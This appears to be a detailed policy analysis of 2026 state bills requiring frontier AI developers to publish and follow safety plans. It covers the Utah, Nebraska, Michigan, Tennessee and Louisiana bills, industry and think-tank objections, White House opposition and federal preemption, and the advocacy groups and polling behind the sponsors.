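Storer and Fiefia somewhat understated what their bills do. A company can quietly abandon a voluntary safety plan, but under LB1083 or HB 286 it is legally required to follow its plan for as long as the plan is in effect. The plan must also cover matters that arise before release, such as how the company secures and uses its unreleased models.

Fiefia told the committee that his bill "doesn't touch development". Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, disagreed. He told Deseret News (2026) that the state should keep a "super light touch" on AI development and worried that HB 286 would affect how companies made future models. He was more comfortable with Fiefia's chatbot bill, which dealt with harm to consumers.

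The sponsors' best reply is that each company would choose its own methods and could change them. This answers the fear that officials would design AI models, but it doesn't show that HB 286 would leave development unaffected. A company that had to publish and follow a plan would probably test more carefully, which was presumably the purpose. The bill could hardly make frontier models safer without influencing development.

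The Libertas Institute, a free-market group in Utah, also denied that the bill was merely about transparency. In a statement reposted in WritingPartners' *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the group objected that the state would force companies to publish accounts of their internal judgments about risk, under threat of million-dollar penalties. It called the term "severe emotional distress" too vague for such penalties and predicted that companies would respond by filtering too much or delaying useful updates.

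The complaint about vagueness is fair for the child-safety provisions, since HB 286 doesn't define severe emotional distress. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by casualties and dollars of damage. Libertas preferred rules based on outcomes, which would let companies work as they liked but hold them responsible for the results. Such rules can work for common harms that a company can afford to pay for, but they work less well for a disaster that kills thousands of people, because the penalty might exceed what the company owns and would come too late for the victims.

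Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, another Utah think tank, told Deseret News that Fiefia's bills could violate the First Amendment by controlling what information users could get from AI. HB 286 didn't regulate the content of model output, so this objection applies better to a chatbot bill. The complaint about forced publication is a separate free-speech issue, and Fiefia's assurance that he wanted no content mandates doesn't address it.

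Libertas also worried about where the bill would lead, calling it a move toward a "precautionary system". The sponsors' words partly support this worry. Storer told the committee that "we cannot manage what we cannot see", which suggests that the state would manage AI to some degree once it had more information. She also called rapid change in AI a reason to "start with" flexible measures.

Her bill did limit how far officials could go without the legislature. Senator Dungan asked whether letting the attorney general revise the definitions was an unlawful delegation of power. Storer called the question legitimate, said the power covered only certain terms and invited suggestions. The attorney general could have brought more companies under the law but could not have added duties such as a compulsory test. Utah's AI office would have recommended changes to the law every year, but only legislators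 could have made them.

Disclosure may well lead to stricter rules if it shows that some companies are careless. That is a problem for someone who opposes all such rules, but less of a problem for a conservative who objects to rules written in ignorance.

### Who would bear the burden

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, called Lightner's bills heavy-handed. It predicted that they would drive AI development out of the state, "likely to China or other Asian economies". It also argued that trial lawyers would profit, partly by bringing class actions against companies that broke HB 4668's rules even if nobody was hurt.

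The prediction about relocation seems exaggerated. HB 4668 defines large developers by the value of the computing they use, so moving an office out of Michigan would not take a company below the threshold. A developer that moved to California would face similar duties to publish and follow a plan. A developer could stop serving Michigan customers, but it would lose the state's market to avoid writing some documents and paying for an audit. The class actions also seem unlikely, since the bill leaves enforcement of its rules on plans, reports and audits to the attorney general.

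The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected in more detail to Nebraska's bill. In a letter to Storer on March 18, 2026, CCIA (2026) argued that LB1083's definitions would cover customer-service chat, workplace software and educational platforms. Storer had already offered her amendment to exclude many such tools, and even the original text covered only large providers of chatbots that minors were likely to use.

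CCIA also objected to the focus on large companies, saying that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small developer makes it. It argued that the duties should therefore depend on the model, not on revenue. This is a good argument about risk, but following it would put more small companies under the law, and Storer accepted a gap in coverage to spare them.

CCIA's letter was wrong to warn of frivolous lawsuits and "exorbitant statutory damages". LB1083 let only employees and job applicants sue, and only over violations of its whistleblower rules. They could recover damages and legal costs, but the bill set no fixed sum per violation.

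CCIA had a better point about honest mistakes. LB1083 gave companies no chance to fix a violation before facing a penalty, and its good-faith exception covered only their statements. A company that misread its own plan could still have owed money, though a court would have had to consider the severity of the violation. The timetable was also a problem, because the law would have taken effect on January 1, 2027, which was also the attorney general's deadline for reviewing the definitions. The attorney general could change them, so a company might have learned that it was covered with no time to prepare. Storer could have fixed both problems without giving up company-written plans.

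### Fifty versions of one law

The Michigan Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Mackinac Center, called HB 4668 well-intentioned but wanted Congress to act instead, to avoid conflicting state rules. CCIA made the same argument in Nebraska. Even if one safety plan is cheap, it would not be cheap to produce 50 different plans, each with its own deadlines and legal risks.

If states copy one another, the extra cost is much smaller. Model Republic, a newsletter, points out that Fiefia modeled HB 286 on California's SB 53 and kept its deadlines for reporting incidents. A company could post much the same safety plan for both states, though it would still have to send reports to two agencies and answer to two attorneys general.

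That reply doesn't cover everything in the bill. Andrew Wood of TechNet, a network of technology executives, told the Utah committee that HB 286 went "well beyond" California and New York and that its mixture of child safety and frontier rules was unworkable. Cabrera reports that Fiefia acknowledged other states didn't require a child protection plan. Michigan's public risk reports every 90 days and Louisiana's annual certification would also have created work that California doesn't require, and each such improvement on the California text strengthened the patchwork objection.

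### Where Michigan's bills fit badly

HB 4668 partly follows the disclosure model, since each company would write its own plan. But The Gander (2025) describes the bill as requiring companies to test for dangerous capabilities and adopt safeguards, which goes beyond telling the public what they already do.

The annual outside audit in Lightner's bill goes further still, because a company would have to open its records to an outsider every year even if no one suspected it of wrongdoing. Fiefia cited his removal of an audit as evidence that HB 286 didn't go too far, so by his standard Lightner's bill was more intrusive.

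The audit would also make the state's promise to enforce the plan more credible. An auditor in Michigan would probably find that Tamarack had skipped its biological weapons test, while Nebraska might never find out. Without an audit, the state intrudes less on the company but must rely more on its honesty.

Lightner's companion bill, HB 4667, covers the use of AI to commit crimes and does not concern disclosure. The Mackinac Center argued that its definition of AI was broad enough to include sorting a spreadsheet, so a small business owner who committed a minor offense could face an additional eight-year sentence. The bill's requirement of criminal intent would protect innocent spreadsheet users but might not protect someone who used a spreadsheet to plan a petty fraud. Eight years would be a harsh penalty for that offense.

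The center also objected that fraud and scams are already illegal, with or without AI. That is a strong argument against much of HB 4667, but it has little force against HB 4668, because a developer that fails to publish a safety plan has not committed fraud.

### Whether disclosure would reduce the risks

Fiefia told Deseret News that competition had made safety an afterthought for AI companies. A binding plan could help. If Tamarack's managers wanted to skip a test, its lawyers could tell them it was illegal, and its engineers could report them. Published plans would also let researchers, customers and legislators compare companies, which might embarrass those that promised little.

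The penalties might be too small to change a company's decision. TechBuzz News (2026) raised this doubt about HB 286 before its first hearing. Six weeks of Tamarack's revenue is about $92 million. If waiting for the biologists cost Tamarack 3% of that, it would lose more than the two maximum penalties combined. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might hurt more than the penalty, but only if someone discovered the violation.

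The public would also have seen less than Storer suggested. She said incident reports would ensure that the attorney general and the public were "not the last to know when something goes wrong". The Nebraska bill would have let the state withhold those reports from public records requests, along with the summaries of risks from in-house use. Some secrecy makes sense, since a report about stolen model weights could help other thieves. But withholding these documents would have left the public to depend mainly on what companies chose to put in their plans and release summaries.

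Disclosure would probably work best at stopping a company from abandoning precautions it already considers necessary. It would do less about a company that never promised those precautions, or about a danger that nobody knows how to test for. Doris points out that safety testing is a young science. That is a good reason for legislators not to write the tests, but it also means the companies' own tests may miss something.

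A state that waited to learn from the first plans and incident reports before writing stricter rules could also be too late, if Doris was right about timing. He told the Nebraska committee that many experts expected a "much scarier place" within a year, and Nebraska's law would not have taken effect for almost 11 months after he spoke.

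## State authority and White House opposition in Utah and Tennessee

Fiefia gave assurances that HB 286 did not interfere with AI development, but the White House still objected, calling the bill "unfixable" in February 2026. Two months later, the White House was less opposed to Zachary and Yager's bill in Tennessee. It suggested cuts, which Yager made. Neither bill became law.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

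Congress can override state AI laws but has so far declined to. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a later attempt to put preemption in the annual defense bill also failed.

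President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. However, the order directed the officials who would draft a federal AI law not to propose overriding state child safety protections.

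An executive order instructs federal officials, not state legislatures, so this one repealed no state laws, and its power over the states came from the threat of lawsuits and lost money. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the Justice Department's suit against Colorado's AI law when Colorado replaced that law with a lighter one in May 2026.

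In a framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while still letting them regulate how people use AI.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill would let states keep their rules protecting minors. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that transparency and incident reporting were central to HB 286.

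Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which changed the bill's prospects. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Utah could not add its own safety-plan requirement under the July text, but it could under the November outline if the requirement were stricter than the federal one.

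As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither version. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

### How HB 286 stopped in the Utah House

The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee voted unanimously for HB 286, but by early February White House officials were trying to stop it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, they spoke to Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward. An unnamed source said that the officials offered no specific changes, and that one of them said there was nothing Fiefia could do to make him happy.

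Fiefia confirmed part of this account, telling Axios in a statement that he appreciated the White House's engagement but that "we did not fully align on the path forward". The talks and the disagreement are well documented. The claim that officials refused to negotiate rests on one unnamed person, though the memo that followed makes it easy to believe.

*Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs dated February 12, states that the administration is "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It does not identify an objectionable clause, offer a legal argument or propose an amendment.

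Axios reported that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the state Senate majority leader, although the bill was still in the House. Cullimore already had doubts about HB 286. House members now had reason to think the Senate might kill the bill even if they passed it.

A few days later Fiefia presented HB 286 on the House floor and told the story of Adam Raine. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside on the calendar so the House can return to it later. The House had not held a final vote on it when the session ended on March 6.

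Later accounts of the bill's end differ. Broadband Breakfast's profile of Fiefia incorrectly says that the bill died in the Senate; it never left the House. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes that Fiefia withdrew it. Fiefia may have given up on it at some point, but Snider's motion took it off the floor.

The bill very likely stalled because of the White House memo. It had met no opposition in committee, and it stopped advancing within days of the memo. Cabrera reports that Speaker Mike Schultz, who sympathized with the administration's concerns, promised only that the House would keep studying the bill.

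However, the memo may have just given House leaders a good reason to do what they already preferred. Cabrera reports that Republican leaders in Utah were unwilling to regulate how companies develop AI because they feared that companies would move abroad to find laxer laws.

Circling the bill also spared House Republicans a recorded vote, in which each would have had to oppose either their own party's White House or a bill that its sponsor had just linked to a teenager's death. As a result, no roll call shows how many would have supported Fiefia.

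### Governor Cox's position

Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, defended the states' power to regulate AI. Before Trump signed the December order, Cox argued that states should protect children from AI's harms. *White House AI Policy Update*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, quotes him as saying that "regulation should be left to the states". Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that about a week after the memo, he said at a Politico event for governors that states must have a role in regulating AI, including on child safety.

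Model Republic, which supported HB 286, read Cox's remarks as pushback against the White House. That is a fair reading on the question of state power, but none of the remarks endorses the bill itself. Cox could have thought that Utah had the right to pass HB 286 and still have disliked parts of it. The bill never reached his desk, so he never had to decide whether to sign it.

### Tennessee's early votes

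Tennessee legislators usually introduce matching bills in both chambers. Zachary sponsored HB 1898 in the House, and Yager sponsored SB 2171 in the Senate. LegiScan shows that the House bill passed a House subcommittee 7 to 0 on March 18, the Commerce Committee 20 to 0 on March 25 and the Government Operations Committee 11 to 0 on March 30.

The bill still contained its frontier duties when the Commerce Committee approved it 20 to 0. According to Citizen Portal, Zachary told members that the bill addressed catastrophic risk from frontier models as well as risks to children from chatbots. Members also knew about the federal dispute, because they asked whether the bill would conflict with federal guidance. Zachary answered that he had drafted it to avoid superseding federal action. The vote is some evidence that Tennessee Republicans would accept frontier rules, though committee members often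 approve a bill just to keep it moving.

Yager presented his version to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 24. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that he told members, "Dear to my heart, it protects children." FastDemocracy lists a 9 to 0 vote that appears to be this committee's.

### The White House call to Yager

On April 7 Yager brought SB 2171 to the Senate Commerce and Labor Committee with a new amendment. "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House," he said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said a phone call that morning had led to the amendment, which would "delete some portions of the bill". The bill would no longer regulate a company just for being a frontier developer, and he said it would cover "only chatbots".

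According to Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), an AI-written summary, the narrowed bill kept the original's main duties for large chatbot providers, which the attorney general would enforce.

The committee approved the narrower bill 6 to 3. This was the first recorded opposition to SB 2171 or HB 1898, and oddly, it came only after the bill had been weakened. The tally does not show whether the three senators objected to any regulation of chatbots, to a late amendment suggested by Washington, or to the loss of the frontier duties.

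Yager's statement is the best evidence of the White House's role in Tennessee because he was describing his own bill at a public hearing, and admitting to the call exposed him to accusations of taking orders. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article for the conservative Daily Signal, also quotes him on the call but places his remarks on the Senate floor. Axios and MultiState both place them in committee, which fits the committee's vote that day.

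On April 14, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told Tennessee's AI Advisory Council that the White House had reviewed the bill, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). He said the version headed to the Senate floor incorporated the White House's feedback. Yager's words confirm that the White House influenced the text, but only Doris described a review of the whole bill. As a supporter, he had reason to present it as acceptable to the administration.

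The White House did not dispute either account. An official told Axios the administration was "eager to work with partners" on its national framework, and a person familiar with the matter said the bills had come up in broader conversations with state officials. None of the accounts lists the clauses the White House wanted removed, so Yager might have cut exactly what the White House asked for, or more in the hope of ending the dispute.

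The amendment records support Yager's account over StateScoop's article, which describes the bill as still requiring plans for catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists a fiscal memo dated April 7, the day of the call, for an amendment with the drafting number 17065. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) gives the same number for a Senate amendment filed three days later. The House adopted its copy of the amendment on the floor, so its members most likely voted on a bill that covered only chatbots.

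### Why the Tennessee Senate stopped

The full Senate took up SB 2171 on April 15 and sent it back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. On April 16 the House adopted Zachary's own narrowing amendment 92 to 1, then passed HB 1898 94 to 0. The Senate received the House bill on April 20 and gave it a first reading, which is a formality. The legislature adjourned for good on April 23, according to Baker Donelson's *The 114th Tennessee General Assembly Adjourns Sine Die* (2026), and both versions died.

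Neither the bill's recorded history nor the press coverage gives a reason for the Senate's decision. Lack of time is a weak explanation, even though the session had only eight days left. SB 2171 was already on the floor, and a vote that afternoon would have been quicker than sending it back to committee.

Pressure from Washington may also have continued, but Yager had already made the cuts the White House suggested, and no account mentions a second call. Technology companies still had reason to resist because the remaining rules applied to their chatbots.

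A disagreement over the text seems more likely, though this is only a guess from the order of events. BillTrack50 lists two further amendments filed on April 14, the day before the Senate sent the bill back. Senators may have wanted more time to consider new language in a bill that had already split a committee. The session was about to end, so any delay was enough to kill the bill.

The House's unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because by April 16 the bill no longer contained the frontier duties and the Senate had already set its own version aside. House members could support child safety on the record with little expectation that the bill would become law.

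### The sponsors' case for acting without Congress

Fiefia has made the fullest case for state authority. Speaking in Washington in December 2026, he argued that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. He called them "laboratories of democracy" that could try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he did not expect Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

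In June, Fiefia had been one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter opposing the freeze in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge other state laws. The draft nominally left states in charge of how people use AI, but a company could argue that a rule about a chatbot's behavior was really a rule about how to build the model.

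As a laboratory for other states, Utah could test whether companies obey a disclosure law and whether incident reports are useful to officials. It would be much harder to test whether the law made AI safer, because developers usually release the same model everywhere. Any improvement prompted by Utah's law would also reach states without one, such as Idaho, so they could not serve as a comparison.

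Fiefia told the December audience that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under that division, the frontier half of his own bill, HB 286, would be a federal matter. His position would be consistent if Utah meant to act only until Congress did, but the bill deferred to federal rules only on incident reporting.

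Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator in Missouri, made a similar argument for his bill to hold the owners and operators of AI systems responsible for harm the systems cause. He told Mitchell that he would prefer Congress to act, but it had not, and voters had elected him to do what he could. Two fellow Republicans had stalled the bill because they feared losing federal broadband money. Mitchell puts the amount at almost $90 million and MultiState at $900 million.

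Nicola replied to his colleagues that Texas had passed AI rules without losing any money. If he was right, the order's funding threat was less certain to be carried out than many legislators assumed. He also said that being threatened made him "want to push back even harder", though by then he was on the eleventh version of his bill and willing to soften it for developers.

Supporters of state bills also objected to how the White House intervened. ParentsRISE!, a parents' group that backed HB 286, wrote that "unelected officials in DC" had not earned the authority to kill it. An unnamed Republican legislator complained to Axios about "unelected bureaucrats". The complaint about elections is not very strong, because a president's staff may lobby state legislators like anyone else. The parents had a stronger objection, which was that the memo did not identify what was wrong with the bill, so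 Fiefia could not rebut a criticism or offer a compromise.

### The administration's case for one national rule

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said he wanted to prevent a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would hold back innovation, especially by small start-ups. The administration also preferred light regulation because it saw AI as a contest with China.

The point about start-ups is a weak objection to the frontier duties in HB 286 and HB 1898, which applied fully only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. NetChoice (2026) nevertheless told a Tennessee committee that SB 2171 would force a Nashville health care start-up with $3 million in seed funding to hire outside auditors. The bill did not require audits, and its revenue thresholds would have excluded that company.

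NetChoice made a better argument about incident reports, which was that companies should send them through one federal channel rather than to a state attorney general. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, federal agencies would be far better placed to respond than state officials. Schultz raised a similar concern when he objected to putting national security matters into state law. A bill could address this concern by having the state pass reports to a federal agency, as Miller's bill in Louisiana would have allowed.

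Developers sell the same models across the country, so strict rules in one large state can change products for people who can't vote there. A national law would give those people a say through Congress. This is probably the strongest reason to prefer federal rules, but it applies more to a state that dictates how a model must work than to one that asks developers to publish a plan.

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at the December event that differing state rules and definitions cost small businesses the most. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on CCIA's growth assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of almost no use for judging the cost of a few frontier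 safety laws that apply to a handful of companies.

All of these arguments support having a national rule, but Congress had not written one when the White House intervened in Utah and Tennessee and asked them to wait for it. Waiting would have left a smaller gap in protections against catastrophic risk than in protections for children, because California's SB 53 already required the largest developers to publish safety plans but imposed no child-safety duties.

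The White House probably also had a tactical reason to oppose HB 286. Axios noted that Utah's bill, together with California's law, could set a national standard in practice while Congress prepared for another fight over preemption. The administration could more easily blame Democratic states for the patchwork of state AI laws if Republican states did not pass laws like California's.

The White House's tactics may have lost it support in the Senate. An unnamed person involved in the Tennessee legislation, who disliked the White House's intervention, told Mitchell that it had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation" by intervening in the home states of Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, two Republican senators whose support it needed for a federal law.

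Obernolte, a Republican, opposes state frontier rules but wants strict federal ones. His June draft with Trahan would have required outside audits of large developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fiefia's HB 286 had no audit requirement and much lower penalties.

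### Whether the child-safety exception covered HB 286

Mintz describes the exception in Section 8(b) of the executive order as a list of the kinds of state law, including child-safety protections, that officials should not propose to preempt when they recommend a federal law. The exception does not commit the White House to staying neutral on such bills in state legislatures, so the February memo did not break the order, whatever HB 286 contained.

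Only part of the bill was the kind of law that the order was meant to leave alone.

| Part of HB 286 | Does it fit the child-safety exception? |
|---|---|
| Child-protection plans for chatbots | Yes |
| Reports of child-safety incidents | Yes |
| Safety plans and risk summaries for catastrophic risks | No |
| Reports of other safety incidents, such as the theft of a model | No |
| Whistleblower protection | In part, since it covers reports about both kinds of risk |

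NetChoice read the exception this way when it opposed Tennessee's similar bill, arguing that duties about catastrophic risk fell "well outside" it. Doris disagreed, telling Tennessee's advisory council that the bill qualified because it focused on child safety and transparency and did not prescribe how companies build their models. His argument stretches the exception, which protects laws about children but not disclosure laws in general. According to NetChoice, the order also directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in unconstitutional ways, so disclosure requirements could make a bill a target.

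On this reading, the White House could object to half of HB 286 without contradicting its order, but calling the whole bill "unfixable" is harder to defend. Sacks had said of child safety that "we're not pushing back on that", and Fiefia could have deleted the catastrophic-risk duties and kept the rest. Yager made the same change to SB 2171 in April, at the White House's suggestion.

This may be partly because Utah's child-safety duties, unlike Tennessee's, applied only to large frontier developers. If the administration objected to singling out frontier developers, deleting the catastrophic-risk duties from HB 286 would not have been enough. Fiefia would also have had to change which companies the bill covered, but he could have borrowed that language from Tennessee's bill.

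The administration may instead have changed its approach between February and April. Its March framework listed more clearly what officials would tolerate, and by then they had been criticized for opposing a Republican bill about children without giving a reason. When Nicola called the White House about his Missouri bill that spring, its director of intergovernmental affairs gave specific objections, including that some penalties were "a bit steep". According to Axios, Fiefia never received specific objections.

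### What resisting and revising achieved

Fiefia kept his bill intact and Yager gave up the frontier half of his, but neither bill became law. The White House apparently offered Fiefia no compromise, so the outcome can't fairly be blamed on his stubbornness. Yager's failure doesn't show that compromise is useless, because the Tennessee Senate may have stopped work on his bill for reasons unrelated to Washington.

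A chatbot-only version of HB 286 might also have failed, even with White House approval. Utah's House easily passed Fiefia's companion chatbot bill, but state senators had their own objections and rejected it.

In 2027, Yager would have to persuade colleagues to restore duties that he had asked them to remove. Fiefia plans to bring back his original bill that year as a newly elected state senator. In December, he said Utah lawmakers were considering mandatory audits, which he had taken out of HB 286. They were still working out how to stop companies from choosing friendly auditors and how to require audits without expanding government.

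An audit requirement would probably make the White House more hostile, but it could help the bill survive a federal law. If Congress adopted the floor Trahan outlined, Utah could keep only rules that protected people more than the federal ones did. A bill that merely copied California's rules might not qualify.

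## Advocacy groups, polls and careers behind the sponsors' stated reasons

Sponsors state reasons for a bill to win votes, and those reasons may differ from their motives for wanting it. Yager told a Tennessee committee that his bill protected children, and that may be why he carried it. He may also have said so because the White House tolerated child-safety laws, or because few senators like to vote against protecting children. His motive doesn't change how good his argument is, but it helps predict whether Republicans like him will keep sponsoring frontier bills when doing so becomes harder.

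Motives can only be inferred from behavior, and conviction explains some behavior better than convenience does. A legislator who worked on a subject before any outside group asked probably cared about it already. One who persists with a bill despite conflict with their own party probably wants more than publicity. A sponsor who has introduced earlier bills on related problems is also less likely to have taken on the new one as a favor. These signs can mislead, since a fight with Washington may be popular at home, and a legislator with no earlier bills can be sincere.

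### The Secure AI Project and Encode AI

Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project was active in four of the five states. He testified in Michigan and Nebraska, briefed Tennessee's AI Advisory Council, and registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025, three months before Fiefia introduced HB 286. Doris is a former Army officer and Democratic Senate staffer. He reused some of his testimony, including a warning about a "much scarier place" within a year, which he gave to Michigan legislators in June 2025 and later to the Nebraska committee.

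His employer is a small nonprofit that helps lawmakers write policies on severe risks from advanced AI. It was also one of the official sponsors of California's SB 53, according to *Secure AI Project endorses Tom Steyer for governor*, an announcement by the Democratic candidate's campaign. The group therefore knew SB 53 well when it began working in Republican states, which probably explains much of the resemblance between that law and the 2026 bills.

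The Secure AI Project does not publicly disclose its donors, as the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) points out. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That organization is the main charitable vehicle of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor, and it funds a great deal of AI safety work. It may well fund the Secure AI Project too, but Beckstead's former job there doesn't prove that it does.

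Encode AI, a youth advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, worked alongside the Secure AI Project in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Revanur said in 2023 that most of its money came from the Omidyar Network, the billionaire Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that tax documents for 2024 show $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the same network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, which two Democratic donors run. Encode's California policy lead used to work for Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

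The two groups work with legislators from both parties, and Encode calls itself nonpartisan. It also supported the Take It Down Act, a federal law Trump signed against sexual deepfakes.

Neither group has a known role in Louisiana. The Examiner's two articles describe lobbying in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah but do not mention Miller's SB 474. Miller could have copied the California and New York texts without help, since both are public. His bill lacks the child-safety half that the Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills share. He may have taken up the subject without either group's influence, though a lack of press coverage is weak evidence of that.

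### Whether outsiders supplied the bills

The Examiner argues that the two groups helped drive the split between the White House and Republican legislators. In Nebraska, both groups hired the same law firm to lobby within days of each other in early January 2026, and Storer introduced LB1083 on January 15. The groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March, which the Examiner calls a considerable sum for a state campaign, though it gives no figure for what technology companies spent. In Utah, the Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the state House, as a lobbyist. Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on January 14, and Fiefia unveiled HB 286 five days later.

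The groups acknowledged helping with the bills. Doris told the Nebraska committee that he had worked with Storer and Senator Carolyn Bosn to develop LB1083. TechBuzz News wrote that the Secure AI Project "helped shape" HB 286. Fiefia credited "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups" in a press release published by Utah Policy.

Accounts differ on whether the groups or the legislators made the first approach. A Secure AI Project spokesman told the Examiner that the group gets "inbound interest" from elected officials. The order of events fits either account. If Storer had asked for help with a bill, the groups would still have hired lobbyists before she introduced it. Legislative sessions in both states begin in January, so lobbying contracts and new bills tend to appear around the same time.

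Legislators also take outside help on all kinds of bills. At the same Nebraska hearing, Senator Brad von Gillern, who had just received a letter from the technology industry group TechNet, asked Senator Eliot Bostar whether the group had brought him LB1185, his chatbot bill. Bostar said he had become interested on his own and worked with industry later. An objection to LB1083 over outside help would also apply to Bostar's bill.

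Lobbyists on the other side can apply much more pressure. Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative in Vermont, said that 166 lobbyists, about a third of those registered in the state, got involved when she sponsored a data privacy bill, according to AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). Like many state legislators, she has a separate full-time job, and legislators in that position have little choice but to rely on outside expertise if they want to regulate frontier models.

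Some of that expertise comes from other legislators. Priestley and Fiefia lead an AI task force at Future Caucus, a network of younger state lawmakers, whose members trade ideas for bills in group chats and video calls. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, is also a member. HB 286 matches New York's penalties, which Fiefia could have learned about directly from Bores.

Encode's check is harder for Fiefia to explain, and he did not respond when the Examiner asked for comment. Samoa News' *First Tongan-American elected to a state senate calls for new leadership* reports that he said after the November election that "the institutional money didn't come" to his campaign because many organizations won't give to an incumbent's challenger. That would have made a $10,000 gift from an advocacy group especially valuable. But the bill is long enough that Fiefia had almost certainly chosen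 to sponsor it more than five days before he unveiled it. Encode was more likely helping a legislator who already agreed with it than buying a new position, although Fiefia could have expected its support earlier.

Outside groups probably supplied much of the wording in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, but there is much less evidence that the sponsors got their convictions from them. A group looking for a Republican sponsor would naturally approach someone who already distrusted technology companies, as Fiefia and Storer did. The sponsors could also drop parts of the draft. Yager cut the frontier half of his bill after a call from the White House, which would have been unlikely if the groups had controlled him.

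### Parents' groups and religious groups

Doris told the Nebraska committee that he worked with a broad coalition, including child-safety groups and "the religious community". The coalition's members had standing with conservative legislators that a technology policy nonprofit lacked. Suzie Fogarty testified as a member of Mothers Against Media Addiction. She also worked for a Lutheran Family Services program and had spoken to more than 30,000 Nebraska students in three years.

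Several of these groups had followed children's safety online before LB1083. Nate Grasz of the Nebraska Family Alliance listed recent state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and laws requiring age checks for pornography and social media. Marion Miner of the Nebraska Catholic Conference called LB1083 "a logical next step" after the legislature's earlier work on the issue. Storer therefore had local allies for a chatbot bill whether or not anyone from outside the state got involved.

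The frontier half had no comparable local support, and only Doris argued for it at length. Without the Secure AI Project, Storer would probably still have wanted to regulate chatbots, but she probably wouldn't have written a bill about models trained with 10^26 operations.

In Utah, Fiefia told Deseret News that he had met several parents whose children had formed "deep attachments" to chatbots, and one whose child was talked through suicide by a chatbot. These meetings could have been part of a lobbying campaign, since Encode said it had worked with "survivor parents" on policy in Utah. Fiefia's concern could be genuine even if an advocacy group arranged them.

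### What the polls asked

Storer told the Nebraska committee that, in a poll of 500 registered voters in the state, 85% would support requiring AI developers "to implement safety protocols to manage critical risks and child safety". She said 61% worried more that Nebraska would regulate AI too little, and 19% worried more that it would regulate too much. She offered senators copies of the results but did not say at the hearing who had paid for the poll.

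Public Opinion Strategies conducted the Utah poll in January 2026 for the Secure AI Project and Encode. According to Fiefia's press release, 90% of voters supported making developers adopt "safety and security protocols to manage critical risks and protect children", 76% supported the idea strongly, and 71% were more worried about too little regulation than too much. Deseret News reported that 78% wanted legislators to prioritize AI safety bills and that 61% opposed Trump's order on state AI laws. Neither the release nor Deseret News gives the sample size.

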